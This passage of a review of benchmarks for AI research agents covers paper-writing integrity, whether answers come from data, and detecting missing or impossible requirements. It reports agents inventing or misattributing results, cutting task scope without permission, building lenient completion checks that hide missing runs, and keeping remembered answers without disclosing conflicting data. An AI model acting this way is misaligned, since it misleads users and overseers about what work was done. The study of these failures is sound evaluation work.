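Many of the wrong numbers seem to come from agents mixing up their records rather than inventing results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced a sample of reported results from 18 submissions back to the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that an older method had achieved. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. The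 other six numbers had no source in the files, though an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the result.

Misreported numbers and invented experiments both mislead readers, but they need different remedies. Agents could avoid many of the misreported numbers by copying values into the paper directly from labeled result files. That would not stop an agent from describing an experiment it never ran, and the analysis of numbers does not account for the 68 submissions that do this.

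The 114 figure also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6. They chose the sample to include papers that had passed, so we can't simply double the overall pass rate. GPT-6-Astra also judged its own papers in the official grading, which could have favored it. But the Claude judge likewise found the fewest integrity faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, so self-preference probably doesn't explain their lead.

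Checks against human experts give the official judge some support. Scientists who read papers by three of the agents made 41 criticisms of how well the papers met the intended direction, and the judge agreed with every one. This shows that the judge catches faults that experts see, but because Lee and colleagues started from criticisms, it is weaker evidence that the judge would pass a deserving paper.

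### Execution, choices and unreachable targets

The integrity questions separate false reporting from other failures reasonably well. It is harder to tell whether an agent carried out a good plan badly or chose a poor one, because the remaining questions mix the two.

The agents' working records help in some cases. Lee and colleagues examined 64 of them and found that the agent was too lenient in checking its own work in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It built its completion check from that schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished even though four planned runs were missing. This is an execution error, since the plan included the missing runs.

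In 21 records, the agent reduced the scope of the task without permission. An image-processing experiment required 64 filters. GLM-5.3 read this requirement but used 16 filters, along with fewer and smaller images, because it expected the full version to take too long. Its final message listed the smaller settings. The specification was clear on this point, so the failure doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 would notice a missing requirement.

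Other failures are ambiguous. GPT-5.6-Sol tried to improve a model of the forces between atoms in metals. Its method beat the older one in one test, but did worse when trained on the full dataset and on all three additional metals, and missed the target for using less data. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged these shortfalls and wrote the paper. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early. It could also be an honest report of a method that doesn't work, and it is unclear whether a better choice of method would have reached the target.

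The scientists judged the directions promising, but these problems have no reference solution, so nobody knows whether all the success conditions can be met. Judges found that 83 submissions missed required scientific targets, some of which may be impossible to meet. Terminal-Bench-Science largely avoids this uncertainty by running a reference solution, which limits it to problems that somebody has already solved.

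Comparisons like those in the fly study could separate the causes further. If agents did much better with an expert's experimental design, their own design choices would be a large part of the problem. If they still failed, execution would be the more likely cause. Into the Unknown has only one version of each task and no scientist to consult during the run. An agent that finds a requirement too expensive can attempt it anyway or cut it, but can't ask whether a smaller experiment would do.

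## Data-analysis benchmarks: whether a correct answer came from the data

Data-analysis benchmarks are meant to test whether an agent can work out an answer from data. They give the agent a dataset and a question, and score its final answer against a key. But language models already know a lot of science, so an agent may remember the correct answer, or rule out the other options, with little help from the data.

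In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li of Carnegie Mellon University measured how often this happens by editing the data behind existing benchmark questions and checking whether agents' answers changed with it.

Most of their questions came from BAISBench, which uses single-cell data, or tables of how active each gene is in each of thousands of cells. Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o turn the findings of 41 published studies into 193 multiple-choice questions, as described in *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*. In their example prompt, they tell the agent that most answers come mainly from analyzing the data, though some need extra knowledge. The best agent they tested scored about as well as five graduate-level bioinformaticians who divided the questions among themselves.

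Models may have read the original studies in training. In *HeurekaBench*, Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built a similar benchmark and automatically removed easy questions that language models could answer from what they had learned in training. But a filter like this can't show whether a particular correct answer to a remaining question came from the data.

### Keeping, removing and reversing the evidence

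Zhang and Li had to know exactly what evidence an answer depended on before they could edit it. They found 22 BAISBench questions that a single statistic could decide. They dropped four because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, leaving 18 questions from 13 studies.

They made three edited versions of the data for each question:

- To keep the evidence, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors.
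- To remove it, they deleted the relevant gene, deleted a group of cells that the question compares, or made the groups equal.
- To reverse it, they made the data support a different option, for example by swapping the measurements of two genes.

Before running the agents, the researchers chose a reference statistic for each question, the number that decides between the options. They recalculated it on every edited file and accepted the edit only if it had its intended effect, which was to leave the statistic unchanged, make it unusable or make it point to the new option.

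Zhang and Li also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Many files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. They therefore passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove these traces.

One question asks which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon: PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 or PAX7. The reference statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. It is largest for PECAM1, which is also the benchmark's answer. Zhang and Li removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the file. They reversed the evidence by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 had the largest difference.

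Five models made three runs each on every version, and a biomedical agent called Biomni made one, for a total of 16.

| Evidence | Answer the statistic supports | Answers in 16 runs | Runs given full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 | 16 |
| Kept | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 | 16 |
| Removed | None | 16 PECAM1 | 16 |
| Reversed | PAX7 | 11 PECAM1, 5 PAX7 | 11 |

After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that PECAM1 was "not in the dataset's gene list". It then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left".

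### Evidence-grounded accuracy

Zhang and Li combine these responses in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). An agent earns credit for a question only if it does all of the following:

- It answers correctly on the original data.
- When the evidence is gone, it changes its answer or states that the data can't support one.
- When the evidence points to another option, it switches to that option.

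As a formula:

EGA = Pr[a(E) = c* and (a(R) ≠ a(E) or flag(R)) and a(V) = c′]

Here Pr is the share of runs that meet the whole condition, and a(·) is the agent's answer on a given version of the data. E is the original data, R is the version with the evidence removed, and V is the version with the evidence reversed. c* is the original answer, c′ is the answer that V supports, and flag(R) means the agent states that R can't support an answer.

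Accuracy on the PECAM1 question was 100%, but only the three Claude Haiku 4.5 runs met every condition, so EGA was 3/16 (19%). Two GPT-5.6-Terra runs also switched to PAX7 on the reversed data. They earned no credit because, after the deletion, they chose PECAM1 without saying that the data couldn't support an answer.

### Why a single run is not enough

Zhang and Li argue that no score based on one run can establish that an answer came from the data. Two agents could open the original tendon file, run the same code, see the same output and answer PECAM1. If the data were reversed, one would switch to PAX7 while the other would still answer PECAM1, so only the first agent's answer depends on the data. A judge who sees only the original run must give both agents the same score, because their records are identical, including their code and reasoning.

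A single run can't prove that an agent's answer depended on the data, because dependence is about what the agent would have done with different data. The record of that run can still make one explanation more likely, and if it shows that the agent never opened the data files, the answer can't have depended on them. Extra runs can't prove dependence in every case either, since an agent that responds correctly to all three edits might still ignore a fourth.

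### Results on the single-cell questions

The table gives results for all 18 questions. The first three agents are Claude models running in Anthropic's coding agent, and Biomni ran on Claude Sonnet 5. The removed-evidence column gives the share of the benchmark's credit that agents still received. Zhang and Li did not run Biomni without data.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit, evidence removed | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
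|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni | 100% | – | 72% | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. They received 77% of the credit after the evidence was removed, and their EGA was 41%. Random variation doesn't explain these gaps, because two runs on the original data agreed 98% of the time. The agents' answers also stayed the same 98% of the time when the edit kept the evidence.

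The 41% is probably too low, because it excludes answers reached by elimination. Even with PECAM1 deleted, the file shows that none of the other three genes marks endothelial cells. If exactly one option is correct, it must be PECAM1, so an agent that checks the other three has used the data to reach its answer. Roughly one in five correct runs fits this pattern, and counting them would raise the Claude average to about 60%.

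EGA can also give too much credit, because an agent scores for changing its answer after the removal even if it doesn't say why. This accounts for part of Haiku's lead. Under a stricter version that requires an explicit statement, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

The sample covers only 9% of BAISBench, and Zhang and Li chose these questions because one simple statistic decides each of them. Six ask for marker genes, which are often textbook facts, and the Claude agents answered 96% of those without data. The 83% may therefore not hold for the rest of the benchmark. The estimates are also rough because there are so few questions. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. The finding that the most accurate agents had the lowest EGA is not statistically significant.

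Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond these 18 questions. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 reasoning tasks in which agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

### Noticing that the evidence is missing

The data are part of a task's specification, so deleting PECAM1 leaves a requirement missing. Without the multiple-choice options, the question would have no supported answer. A useful response would report that the gene is absent and ask for a complete file.

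In 35% of runs with the evidence removed, the Claude agents stated that the data couldn't support an answer. In 84% of the runs where they stated this, they still gave the benchmark's original answer. Similarly, models given impossible mechanics problems sometimes state a flaw and still report the problem solved.

The 35% understates how often agents noticed a problem. Every run had to end with one of four labels: the data support the answer, partially support it, don't support it, or can't determine it. Opus 5.5 chose "partially supports" on the PECAM1 question even though it had reported the missing gene, so its runs don't count as flags. Only 16% of the Claude runs claimed full support, and average confidence fell from 90 to 69 out of 100. The benchmark doesn't score these labels, so an agent that admitted it was guessing received the same credit as one that claimed full support.

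### Is it wrong to trust prior knowledge?

When the evidence was reversed, the Claude agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. To find out why, Zhang and Li took ten questions and replaced every gene name in the data and text with a meaningless code. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while accuracy with the data fell only from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

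The agents could therefore do the analysis, and their knowledge of the genes had been changing their answers. Using that knowledge wasn't necessarily a mistake. A biologist who sees PAX7 behaving like a blood-vessel gene has good reason to suspect a labeling error, but would have no such reason if the gene names were replaced with codes.

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gives a rule for when evidence should overturn a familiar explanation:

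log [P(new | data) / P(familiar | data)] = log [P(data | new) / P(data | familiar)] + log [P(new) / P(familiar)]

The left side compares the two explanations given the data. The first term on the right measures how much better the new explanation predicts the data, and the second measures how plausible it was beforehand. The new explanation should be preferred when the sum is positive.

In the tendon file, the new explanation is that PAX7 marks endothelial cells. The familiar explanation is that PECAM1 marks them and somebody swapped the two columns. Both predict the same numbers, so the first term is zero and the choice depends on prior plausibility. A swap is far more plausible, and the columns had in fact been swapped. The question's wording further strengthens the case for PECAM1, because editing the data can't change which gene the original researchers used.

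EGA therefore penalizes some good judgment. In another question, Zhang and Li altered the data by moving the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 reported that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. The diagnosis was essentially right, and a scientist would want that warning, but EGA counts the run as a failure to follow the evidence.

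Zhang and Li accept that distrusting the data can be reasonable, but reply that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often, in 67% of runs. That average covers just seven questions, though, and the Claude agents followed the reversal on most of them: in every run on four, in two-thirds of runs on one, and never on the other two, one of which allows a second valid analysis.

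Their other reply is more convincing. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. If an agent decides the data are wrong and doesn't tell the user, the user might miss a corrupted file or a real discovery. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reported opposite conclusions from the same data. A reader who sees only one of those reports can't tell how much the assigned belief influenced it.

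Agents also sometimes prefer a familiar answer when there is no labeling error. Chauhan gave Claude agents data from simulated worlds with altered physical laws and no names to identify them. In one run, drag grew with speed raised to the power 1.6. The agent's own analysis gave about 1.54, but it reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because it was simpler. Four of five runs missed the altered drag law, while four of five recovered an altered law of gravity. Chauhan had completed only two comparison runs with ordinary laws, so these results don't show how much familiarity contributed to the errors.

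Agents do not always hold on to a prior belief. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), all five agents rejected a false claim about particle signals when their data contradicted it. However, that claim came from the prompt, and a model may reject such a claim more easily than one it learned in training.

### Problems that nobody can remember

Simulated data prevent agents from relying on remembered answers. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 129 genetics and medical problems with simulated datasets. Each prompt defines the quantity to estimate but not the method, and the agent must typically make about six dependent choices. It passes only if every number it reports is within a set tolerance. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 28.7% of the time. Li and Ho, who work at OpenAI, found that agents often notice a fault in the data but don't change their analysis to account for it.

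Li and Ho also added requirements that were missing from the problems. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found several underspecified prompts. One asked about a gene's activation without stating that the activation had to result from a structural change in the DNA, so Li and Ho added this condition. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* lists deciding "whether the data can support the question being asked" among a researcher's tasks. But Li and Ho made sure that every problem has a recoverable answer, so an agent never earns credit for concluding that the data can't provide one.

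Zhang and Li used four of these problems, in which an edit changes the true answer in an exactly known way. In one, swapping the patient and control data reverses the sign of the difference between them. The true difference was 2.40 on the original data and −2.40 after the swap. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 and −1.87. Its answer changed exactly as it should have with the data, but both answers were outside the tolerance and scored zero.

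To give credit for this, Zhang and Li checked whether an agent's answer changed in the same way as the true one. The Claude agents' answers did so in 53% of runs. Two runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time, so inconsistency between runs could explain most of the failures. On the original data, the official pass rate was 42% for Opus 5.5, 17% for Sonnet 5 and zero for Haiku 4.5. These scores were low even though the agents were using the data, whereas agents on BAISBench scored highly with little need for the data.

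Agents noticed some kinds of missing evidence much more easily than others. When the patient data were missing, they flagged the problem in 78% of runs. Zhang and Li instead shuffled the genetic data in one problem and the measured traits in another, which destroyed the link between genes and traits. No agent flagged the shuffling. The agents fitted a model and reported no effect, which is a reasonable conclusion because nothing in the files shows that a link ever existed.

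### Changing the scoring and the options

Zhang and Li also tested whether an LLM judge would reward agents for following the evidence. They gave the judge the original answer key and a condensed record of each run on the reversed data. A run that followed the data outscored one that didn't in only 12% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The low figure is partly a result of the setup, because the key was wrong for the reversed data and they hadn't told the judge. When they instructed the judge to give low scores to answers that the agent's own analysis didn't support, the figure rose to 83%, but the judge still gave too much credit to some runs in which the evidence was missing.

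A simpler fix was to add the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to the BAISBench questions. The Claude agents never chose it in 162 runs on the original data. They chose it in 57% of runs with the evidence removed, which cut the credit for the original answer from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet 5 had answered a question about a deleted gene from what it called "prior knowledge", but it declined to answer when the new option was available.

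When the evidence was reversed, agents chose the option only 6% of the time, which is reasonable because those data do support an answer. Offering the option tells the agent that the question might be unanswerable. A scientist who doesn't know that a gene is missing from the file would not give that hint. The 57% figure therefore better supports the claim that agents can recognize missing evidence when reminded than the claim that they would raise it unprompted.

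## QuestBench and StatFormBench: choosing the missing fact or the right analysis

When Zhang and Li added an option stating that the data were insufficient, an agent could choose it without identifying what was missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether a model can identify the missing information. The model gets a problem that usually lacks one fact and must pick the question that would make the problem solvable. StatFormBench, introduced in *Benchmarking Language Models for Statistical Problem Formulation* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tests an earlier step, deciding which statistical problem a user's informal goal amounts to. Neither benchmark involves a conversation, and both score the model's choice against an answer key.

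### A formal definition of underspecification

Li and colleagues treat each task as a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard form in computer science for problems in which unknown values must obey a set of rules. It has five parts:

- X, the variables
- D, the values that each variable can take
- C, the constraints that relate the variables to each other
- A, the assignments, which are the values the task states
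- y, the target, which is the variable the user wants

Suppose a user wants the pressure of the helium in a sealed tank. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature and R a constant, 8.314 J/(mol·K). The amount of gas is its mass divided by its molar mass, n = m/M. The user states that m is 8 g, M is 4 g/mol and V is 0.05 m³. The two equations are the constraints, the three stated values are the assignments, and P is the target.

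Li and colleagues call a task underspecified if and only if

C and A ⇒ not Known(y)

Known(y) means that the task states the target's value or gives enough information to derive it. In the helium problem, n is 8/4 = 2 mol, so P = 2 × 8.314 × T/0.05, or about 333T pascals. The pressure would be about 100,000 pascals at 300 K and twice that at 600 K. The task doesn't give the temperature, so it is underspecified.

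A sufficient set is a group of variables whose values would determine the target. Here T and n together form a sufficient set, but so does T alone. QuestBench includes only problems that need at most one more variable, so a single question is enough.

In the helium problem, the model should therefore ask for T. It might ask for n instead, because n appears in the gas law and the user gave no value for it. But the model can already derive n = 2 mol from m and M, and it would still need T to calculate the pressure. To avoid this mistake, a model has to work backward from P through both equations and check which unknowns it still cannot derive.

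This definition covers only some of the possible faults in a user's request. For example, "pressure" could mean absolute pressure or gauge pressure, which is relative to the surrounding air. Once the user gives the temperature, each meaning leads to a definite answer, so Li and colleagues class this as ambiguity and leave it out. QuestBench also has no tasks with conflicting requirements. If the user added that the tank holds 3 mol, asking for the temperature would not fix the task.

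### The four task sets

Two of the four sets come from school mathematics. For GSM-Q, human annotators discarded word problems that were already ambiguous, then removed a necessary fact from each remaining problem. In one discarded problem, the solver had to find how many minutes remained on a phone plan after daily calls, without being given the day of the month. GSME-Q contains the same kind of problem as GSM-Q, written as equations.

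Logic-Q uses rules about an imaginary person called Alice. Suppose Alice is smart, she is pleasant if she is smart and calm, and she is calm if she is pleasant. To find out whether she is pleasant, a model should ask whether she is calm, because "yes" means she is pleasant and "no" means she isn't. The actual problems have an average of 48 rules.

In Planning-Q, a robot must stack blocks in as few moves as possible, but the model has only a partial description of where the blocks are. If the goal is to put block b on block a, the shortest plan depends on whether another block is on b. In some problems the missing detail doesn't change the shortest plan, so the correct choice is "No questions needed".

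The table gives the best result on each set across the models and prompting styles tested. The last column is for a conventional search program that looks up to ten steps deep.

| Set | Average number of variables | Best model | Correct | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSME-Q | 3.5 | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 100% |
| GSM-Q | 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 100% |
| Logic-Q | 38 | o1-preview | 49.9% | 99.8% |
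| Planning-Q | 46 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 93.9% |

Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so the models they tested are now several generations old. The search program's results suggest that the models failed on logic and planning because they did not search systematically. A current agent that can write and run code could probably build such a program itself.

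The planning score may also be low because the prompt seems to omit a requirement. The answer key is based on the robot needing the shortest plan, but the prompt printed in the paper specifies only "a fully unambiguous plan". Li and colleagues note that if any plan will do, there is no information to gather.

### Wrong questions about problems the models could solve

A model might pick the wrong question because it can't solve the underlying problem. To check this, Li and colleagues restored the missing fact and asked the models to solve the complete versions. They recalculated each model's QuestBench score using only problems that the model had solved in at least one complete version.

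On Planning-Q, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this filter on 4,273 of the 7,500 problems and made the wrong choice on 46% of those. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when told to reason step by step, passed on 5,176 and chose wrongly on 57%. Wrong choices were less common in school mathematics, where Gemini solved the complete versions of 283 of the 288 word problems tested and chose the wrong question for about 44 of them.

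On Logic-Q, the filter barely changed the scores, and Gemini was still wrong 63% of the time. But the filter is too weak here to show much, because a complete logic problem has a yes-or-no answer and a model had to get only one version right to pass. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, answered 51% of the complete problems correctly, which is about chance, yet it passed the filter on 1,101 of 1,150 problems.

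The unfiltered scores are better evidence for Li and colleagues' conclusion that being able to solve a problem is not enough for finding what is missing from it. When told to reason step by step, Gemini answered 89% of the complete logic problems correctly but picked the right question only 35% of the time. Even if it guessed whenever it couldn't work out an answer, it must have solved about 77% of the complete problems without guessing, which is still roughly 40 percentage points above its score for picking the right question.

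### Newer models and more missing facts

In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including QuestBench co-author Zi Wang, extended QuestBench to problems with up to four missing variables. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, nearly saturated the equation problems even with several quantities missing, so the researchers had to write a harder set to separate the models.

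Logic problems were still difficult. When two facts were missing, no model identified the exact pair in more than 40% of problems, and with three missing, none exceeded 20%. With two facts missing, the models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. On average, they mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one less than 1% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also found that models solved the logic problems once they had the missing values. This is stronger evidence than the QuestBench filter provides that the difficulty lies in choosing what to ask.

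One of their new sets, from biology, uses simplified models of gene regulation in which each gene is on or off and rules determine which genes switch others on or off. The AI model must find out the starting states of the genes that determine where the system settles. Huang and colleagues varied how helpfully a program answered questions from four AI models, including GPT-5-mini. In the two more lenient settings, the share of runs that gathered enough information fell by 25 to 42 percentage points as the number of missing variables rose from one to four.

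A run counts as successful on this measure if the model collected enough information to determine the answer, whether or not its final answer was right. Final answers alone can be misleading here, as on BAISBench. For example, on MediQ, an older medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model diagnosed roughly 60–70% of cases correctly without asking any questions.

These experiments also suggest that QuestBench is harsh in counting a wrong first question as a failure. When Huang and colleagues allowed further questions on logic problems, models did almost as well when they found a relevant fact with their second question as when they found one with their first. The difference was within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. In a real conversation, a poor first question may therefore delay the user by only a few seconds, provided the model keeps asking. The models often stopped asking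 too soon, which is a more serious fault.

The logic results probably understate what the best current models can do, because GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models are well behind GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But they do show that the weakness persists in models newer than those in which Li and colleagues first found it.

### Choosing from a list and noticing a gap

QuestBench makes a gap easier to notice than it would be in practice. The prompt includes the instruction "must decide whether you have enough information", and on three of the four sets it also lists possible questions. On Logic-Q the model must name one of Alice's attributes, but the rules already mention all the candidates. In the helium problem, such a prompt would amount to asking the model whether the user should supply V, n or T.

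The mathematics and logic sets also contain no complete problems, so "No questions needed" is always the wrong answer there. Only Planning-Q penalizes a model for asking when nothing is missing.

Li and colleagues ran a separate test without the list. They mixed complete and incomplete problems and told models to give the answer or reply "not sure". They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of incomplete problems a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had picked the right question on 97% of the equation problems, but its F1 score for recognizing the incomplete ones was 22 out of 100. Labeling problems at random would have scored 43 and flagging every problem about 60, so Gemini must have missed most of the incomplete problems.

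Other models did much better on the same problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97 when it reasoned step by step. On planning, though, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o answered "not sure" to only 0.7% to 4.6% of problems when they weren't instructed to reason step by step, even though about 42% of the problems were incomplete.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with people. They used GSM-Q problems without the list of questions, along with problems from another benchmark, and counted a response as correct if the model asked for clarification or otherwise declined to answer. The models did worse than people, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. The 83 people in the analysis also had some help, since they first saw an example of each kind of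 question.

The models often seemed to detect that information was missing but continue anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first quarter of a model's written reasoning was enough to identify the missing information, and much of the rest was redundant. They then trained four models with a reward for stopping once the model had determined whether anything was missing. This improved the models' ability to decline to answer by 14.7% on average and shortened their reasoning by 44%. All the models in this study had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so it shows that training can reduce the problem in small models but provides little evidence about the largest ones.

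Even without a list, a GSM-Q problem is a few sentences long and has one obvious kind of gap, a missing number. IdeaAMBIG, a benchmark about research methods, is closer to the harder task of finding a gap in a scientific text without help.

### From an informal goal to a statistical problem

In QuestBench, somebody has already turned the situation into variables and rules. Scientists often have to do that part themselves. The helium problem, for example, assumes that the ideal gas law is accurate enough, which becomes less true at high pressure. Wang and colleagues test a similar step in statistics, which they call statistical problem formulation. They divide it into two subtasks:

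- In statistical problem classification, the model names the type of problem.
- In variable identification and role assignment, the model picks the relevant variables from the data and decides what each one is for.

This invented item illustrates the format. A clinic has a table with columns for patient number, age, treatment (new drug or no drug), blood pressure before treatment and blood pressure three months later. A doctor asks, "Does the drug work?" For the first subtask, a model might answer that the question compares the averages of two independent groups. For the second, it might make treatment the grouping variable and the change in blood pressure the outcome, and ignore the patient number.

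A response to the second subtask can be partly right. Suppose the answer key contains treatment and both blood-pressure columns, but the model picks treatment, the later pressure and age. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of variables in both sets by the number in at least one. Here it is 2/4, or 50%.

Wang and colleagues built 1,013 samples from five statistics textbooks and a library of data-science cases, covering 20 broad types of problem divided into 85 finer ones. They tested 14 open and closed models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best accuracy in classifying problems into the 85 finer types was 72.0%, and the best score for variable overlap was 63.2 out of 100. No model was consistently best at both subtasks, and more elaborate prompts helped only a little or inconsistently.

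A score of 72.0% is far above chance with 85 categories. But a user needs the model to identify both the problem type and the variables correctly, and two separate averages don't show how often it does. A model that recognizes a comparison of two groups but uses age as the outcome will produce a valid calculation that doesn't answer the doctor's question.

### Whether a goal has one right formulation

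These scores are only as meaningful as the answer key, and an informal goal can have more than one good formulation. *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?* (2024) allows for this in StatQA, an earlier benchmark in which models choose data columns and statistical methods. Its answer key lists every applicable method for each question.

The name of a method may not settle the formulation either. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) argues against classifying statistical models in a flat list because one model can serve several purposes. One of its examples is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In the clinic, a researcher could use it with treatment as a predictor, to estimate how the drug affects a patient's chance of reaching a healthy blood pressure, or with treatment as the outcome, to estimate which patients were likely to receive the drug.

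Sometimes two reasonable formulations give different answers. Suppose the clinic's averages are:

| Group | Pressure before | Pressure after |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 160 | 150 |
| No drug | 140 | 140 |

One analysis compares the changes in blood pressure. It fell by 10 points in the drug group and did not change in the other group, so the drug appears to lower blood pressure by 10 points.

Another analysis compares patients who started at the same pressure. Suppose that within each group, a patient who starts 10 points higher than another ends only 5 points higher on average. The drug group started 20 points above the other group, so we would expect it to end 20 × 0.5 = 10 points above even if the drug did nothing. It ended exactly 10 points above, so the drug appears to have no effect.

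Statisticians know this as Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The first assumes that without the drug, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The second assumes that without the drug, patients with the same starting pressure would have ended at the same pressure on average, whichever group they were in. If the clinic had assigned the drug at random, the groups would have started at about the same pressure and the two analyses would usually agree. Here the groups started 20 points apart, so somebody needs to find out how the clinic decided who got the drug.

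Both analyses use the same three columns, so a measure of overlap could give them identical scores unless it also compared each column's role. The first analysis treats the earlier blood pressure as part of the outcome, and the second adjusts for it. Textbook exercises probably cause fewer such problems than real requests, because their writers usually have one method in mind. Still, the best model got 28% of classifications wrong, and some of those could be defensible alternatives. An expert review of those errors, like the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, would show how many.

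In StatFormBench, the model must infer the problem from the goal and the data, and it can't ask the user questions. If a model asked the doctor how the clinic chose patients for the drug, it would be asking about the most important fact, but its question wouldn't match any category in the answer key. SCICONVBENCH lets models ask a simulated user such questions.

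## Mechanics problems made impossible: solving versus rejecting

An incomplete problem in QuestBench becomes solvable once the user supplies the missing fact, but a model should reject an impossible problem as written. A model that can solve a sound problem won't necessarily reject an impossible version of it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) of Santa Clara University tested both abilities by giving 14 models 30 pairs of engineering mechanics problems. Each pair consists of a sound problem and a copy with one value or assumption changed to make the situation impossible.

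### A beam that has to lift

In one pair, a beam 7.8 m long lies on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. A load of 130 kilonewtons (kN) presses on the beam 3.7 m from its left end, and a load of 510 kN presses 6.2 m from the same end.

A rough calculation shows why the left end rises. Together the loads act like a single load of 640 kN at

(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2)/640 = 5.69 m

A rigid beam stays fully in contact with such a bed only if the combined load acts within the middle third of its length, here between 2.6 m and 5.2 m. The combined load acts at 5.69 m, which would lift the left end off the bed. The beam in the problem also bends, and the full calculation puts the left end 3.49 mm above its starting position.

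A dial gauge at the left end reads 3.49 mm upward in the sound problem and 2.84 mm downward in the flawed twin. Everything else is the same, including the five quantities the model must find, such as the length of beam still touching the bed. The flawed twin therefore has conflicting requirements. The user may have misread the gauge or entered a load wrongly, and the problem gives no way to tell which.

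The 30 pairs contain six of this kind and six of each of the following:

- a beam across two spans, under a load greater than the one that makes it collapse
- a curved strip that is supposed to snap from one shape to another, but is too shallow to snap
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts
- a disk fitted tightly around a shaft, which the problem describes as still tight after a test that has loosened it

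### Checking that the flaws are real

Physicists had found many accidental faults in the questions and answer keys of physics benchmarks. To avoid such faults, Yang and Wang solved every problem with two separately written programs that used different numerical methods. They kept a problem only if the programs agreed on every numerical answer to one part in a million.

Both programs use the same equations, so this check could miss a mistake in the equations. Yang and Wang therefore repeated some of the calculations in OpenSees, an established program for simulating structures in earthquakes. The results confirmed every planted flaw in three of the five kinds of problem. They did not run this extra check on the turbine disk or the disk on a shaft.

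They also discarded problems that a reader could interpret in two ways with noticeably different answers, and problems where a common textbook shortcut came close to the right answer.

### How the replies are scored

The prompt instructs the model to act as an expert mechanical engineer, solve the problem without tools, and end with a status of "solved" or "cannot solve", plus any numerical answers. It gives no warning that a problem might be flawed, just as a user who hadn't noticed their own mistake would give none.

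A program then scores the reply:

| Version | "Solved", with numbers | "Cannot solve", or a required answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct if every answer is close enough to the key | False alarm |
| Flawed | Missed flaw | Correct rejection |

The program doesn't check whether the model explained the flaw, so Yang and Wang measured recognition separately. A model counts as recognizing a flaw if its reply identifies the planted contradiction or impossibility, whatever status it reports. GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the replies without knowing which model had written them, and GPT-6-Astra settled their disagreements. All three were also among the models tested, and no human expert checked the labels.

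### Models that solve but don't reject

The table gives each model's results, including its score on a separate set of 25 sound problems.

| Model | Solved, of 25 | Flawed problems rejected, of 30 | Flaws recognized, of 30 | False alarms, of 30 |
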